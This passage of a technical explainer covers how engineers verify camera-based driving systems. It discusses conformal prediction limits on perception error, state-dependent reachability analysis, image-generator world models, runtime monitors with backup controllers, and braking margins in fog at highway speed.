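Every row used the same perception networks and weather, so the controller seems to affect whether a non-conforming reading ends in a crash, or how often the car reaches positions where such readings occur. Because 8.8% of states were outside the set, conformance probably also failed at times in the 33 successful runs, and the proof would not cover the runs where it did.

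In both studies, the proof covers the controller, but the evidence for conformance comes only from testing a network in a simulator. The ACC test was also easier than real driving because a simulated depth camera supplied the distance once YOLOv8 had found the vehicle, so the software did not have to estimate the distance from a flat image.

### Turning test errors into a limit

Conformal prediction makes the empirical claim more precise by using a set of measured errors to calculate a limit, with a stated probability that the next error will not exceed it.

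Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 test drives and want a limit that holds for 95% of drives. They set the limit at the 95th smallest of these errors. If the next drive is like the earlier ones, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the limit. With N drives and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest.

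The calculation works for any network and any pattern of errors. It uses one number per drive because successive images are too alike to count as separate tests.

High confidence still requires many drives. A finite limit requires at least 19 drives for 95% confidence, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. Confidence of 95% is low for a car, because an owner who makes two trips a day would exceed the limit about once every ten days, though exceeding it does not necessarily cause a crash.

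The method also assumes that future drives resemble the test drives. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new drives would not change the probabilities. A limit calculated from summer driving is not guaranteed to hold in snow. Even when the test drives include every season, the 95% is an average over all drives. If one drive in 20 is in fog, the limit could fail on every foggy drive and still hold 95% of the time.

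Changing the controller can also invalidate the assumption, because the camera records different images when the car steers differently. Engineers would need new test drives after such a change or after retraining the network.

### Different limits for different situations

A single limit for the whole drive has to allow for the worst moment. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues instead divide the possible states into regions and calculate a limit for each. To keep the overall failure rate at 5%, they split the 5% among the regions, for example 1% for each of five regions. A search program chooses the boundaries between regions.

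Reachability analysis then calculates every state the system could reach at each step, given its starting states and the permitted errors. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe with the stated probability. Safety is easier to show when the sets of reachable states are smaller.

They tried the method on two tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from blurred images. The other task is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares the method with an existing one that varies the limit over time instead of by state. For each method, it gives the result with the smallest total set of reachable states.

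| Task | Method | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | By state, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | By time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | By state, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | By time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, the new method's sets were 21% smaller than the old method's but took more than five times as long to compute. With only two regions, the new method did worse than the old one. For the racing car, the two methods' sets were practically the same size, but the new method proved that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the wall, compared with 20 for the old method, and its limits held in more of the test runs.

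Two hundred hours of computing for five seconds of driving is a lot, but a carmaker would do this work before sale. Separate limits for near and far vehicles should suit ACC, because camera error grows steeply with distance. The car would be able to follow closely in slow traffic without the large margin that a distant vehicle requires.

### A network in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the real perception network in the proof but replaces the camera with a second network. This image generator is trained to produce the image the camera would capture in each state, for example with a stopped car 30 metres ahead. Bound propagation can then carry a range of distances and speeds through the image generator, the perception network, the controller and a model of the car's motion, one time step after another, until the car stops.

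Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed perception and controller together for emergency braking towards a stationary obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In the grayscale version, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method proved 6,536 cells safe and found at least one failure in each of the other 3,464. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. In the colour version, the method has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, and nearly all the rest await analysis.

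These results apply to generated images, so their value depends on how accurate those images are. The complete grayscale result relies on an older image generator that scored 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means an identical structure. The researchers' own model scored 0.823 in colour with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the older colour generator. The older generators vary their images with random numbers that have no physical meaning, whereas the researchers' model uses physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers.

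An average similarity score can also hide the error that matters most. It may hardly change if the model leaves out a distant car that covers four of the 1,024 pixels. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by covering small patches of each image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. They then train their model to be most accurate in the patches where covering changes the action most.

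A braking car's path with the generated images differed from its path with simulator images by an average of 4.45% of the range of possible states. In three simpler tasks, the difference was below 1%. The model generates only one image for each state, which makes proofs easier, but it cannot show the same stopped car in both sunshine and fog.

Changes that make the proof easier can also make the car's perception less accurate. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original network with a smaller one of a different design. The smaller network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. But in ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and only 10 with the original.

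The paper states that no formal guarantee connects its model to a camera, and all its images come from a simulator. Engineers could compare the model with a real camera on test drives and use conformal prediction to bound the difference. The guarantee would then hold only with a stated probability, on roads like those tested.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is software that checks whether perception still seems reliable while the car is driving. If it finds a problem, a simpler backup controller can take over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller drives normally and a verified one takes over when safety is threatened. The main controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, as long as the switch happens while the backup can still keep the car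 safe.

A guarantee that relies on a monitor to detect perception failures depends on how often the monitor misses them. Conformal prediction can limit this miss rate. Suppose a monitor gives each drive a trouble score, and engineers have 99 recorded drives in which perception failed. They set the alarm to sound at or above the fifth-lowest of those scores. The monitor then has at most a 5% chance of missing a new failure of the same kind. The calculation does not limit false alarms, which engineers have to measure on drives without failures. It also does not cover kinds of failure missing from the recordings.

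The backup controller also needs information about the road, and a proof about the controller is of little use if its lane position comes from the same blinded camera. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a second perception path that uses no AI, along with one monitor for the perception networks' outputs and another for unusual scenes. Radar could supply some of the data for such a path, but not the lane lines.

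Many published backups have no proof. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes its backup as a heuristic filter, not a formal guarantee. The backup stops lane changes, cuts speed by 40% and keeps a following distance of 5 metres. The two conditions for switching to it never occurred in the paper's tests. These settings would be dangerous on a highway, where a car travelling at 70 mph would slow to 42 mph and cover the 5 metres in about a quarter of a second.

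### What the car can do at highway speed

If a Level 2 car hands control to the driver on a bend, it can leave its lane before an average driver reacts. The backup therefore has to keep steering by the last reliable lane lines or a map until the driver takes over.

The car can slow down in the meantime. Suppose it enters fog at 70 mph and can now detect a stopped vehicle only 50 metres ahead. As calculated earlier, it can brake gently to a stop within that distance from at most 39 mph. Slowing to that speed at 3 metres per second squared takes 4.7 seconds and 113 metres, and until then the car is going too fast to stop gently within its detection range. An alarm is therefore much more useful while the fog is still thickening than after the image has become useless.

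Braking harder shortens the dangerous stretch but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The needless slowdowns in Teslas led to no known crash, but in fog the driver behind may not see the car slowing until they are close to it.

If the driver never responds, the car eventually has to stop. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for automated driving, falls back on cautious braking when no manoeuvre passes its safety check, but this braking does not carry the same assurance as a checked manoeuvre. If the car stops in a highway lane, other cars' ACC may fail to brake for it because it is stationary. The hard shoulder is usually safer, but to get there the car may have to cross other lanes using the same sensors that set off the alarm.
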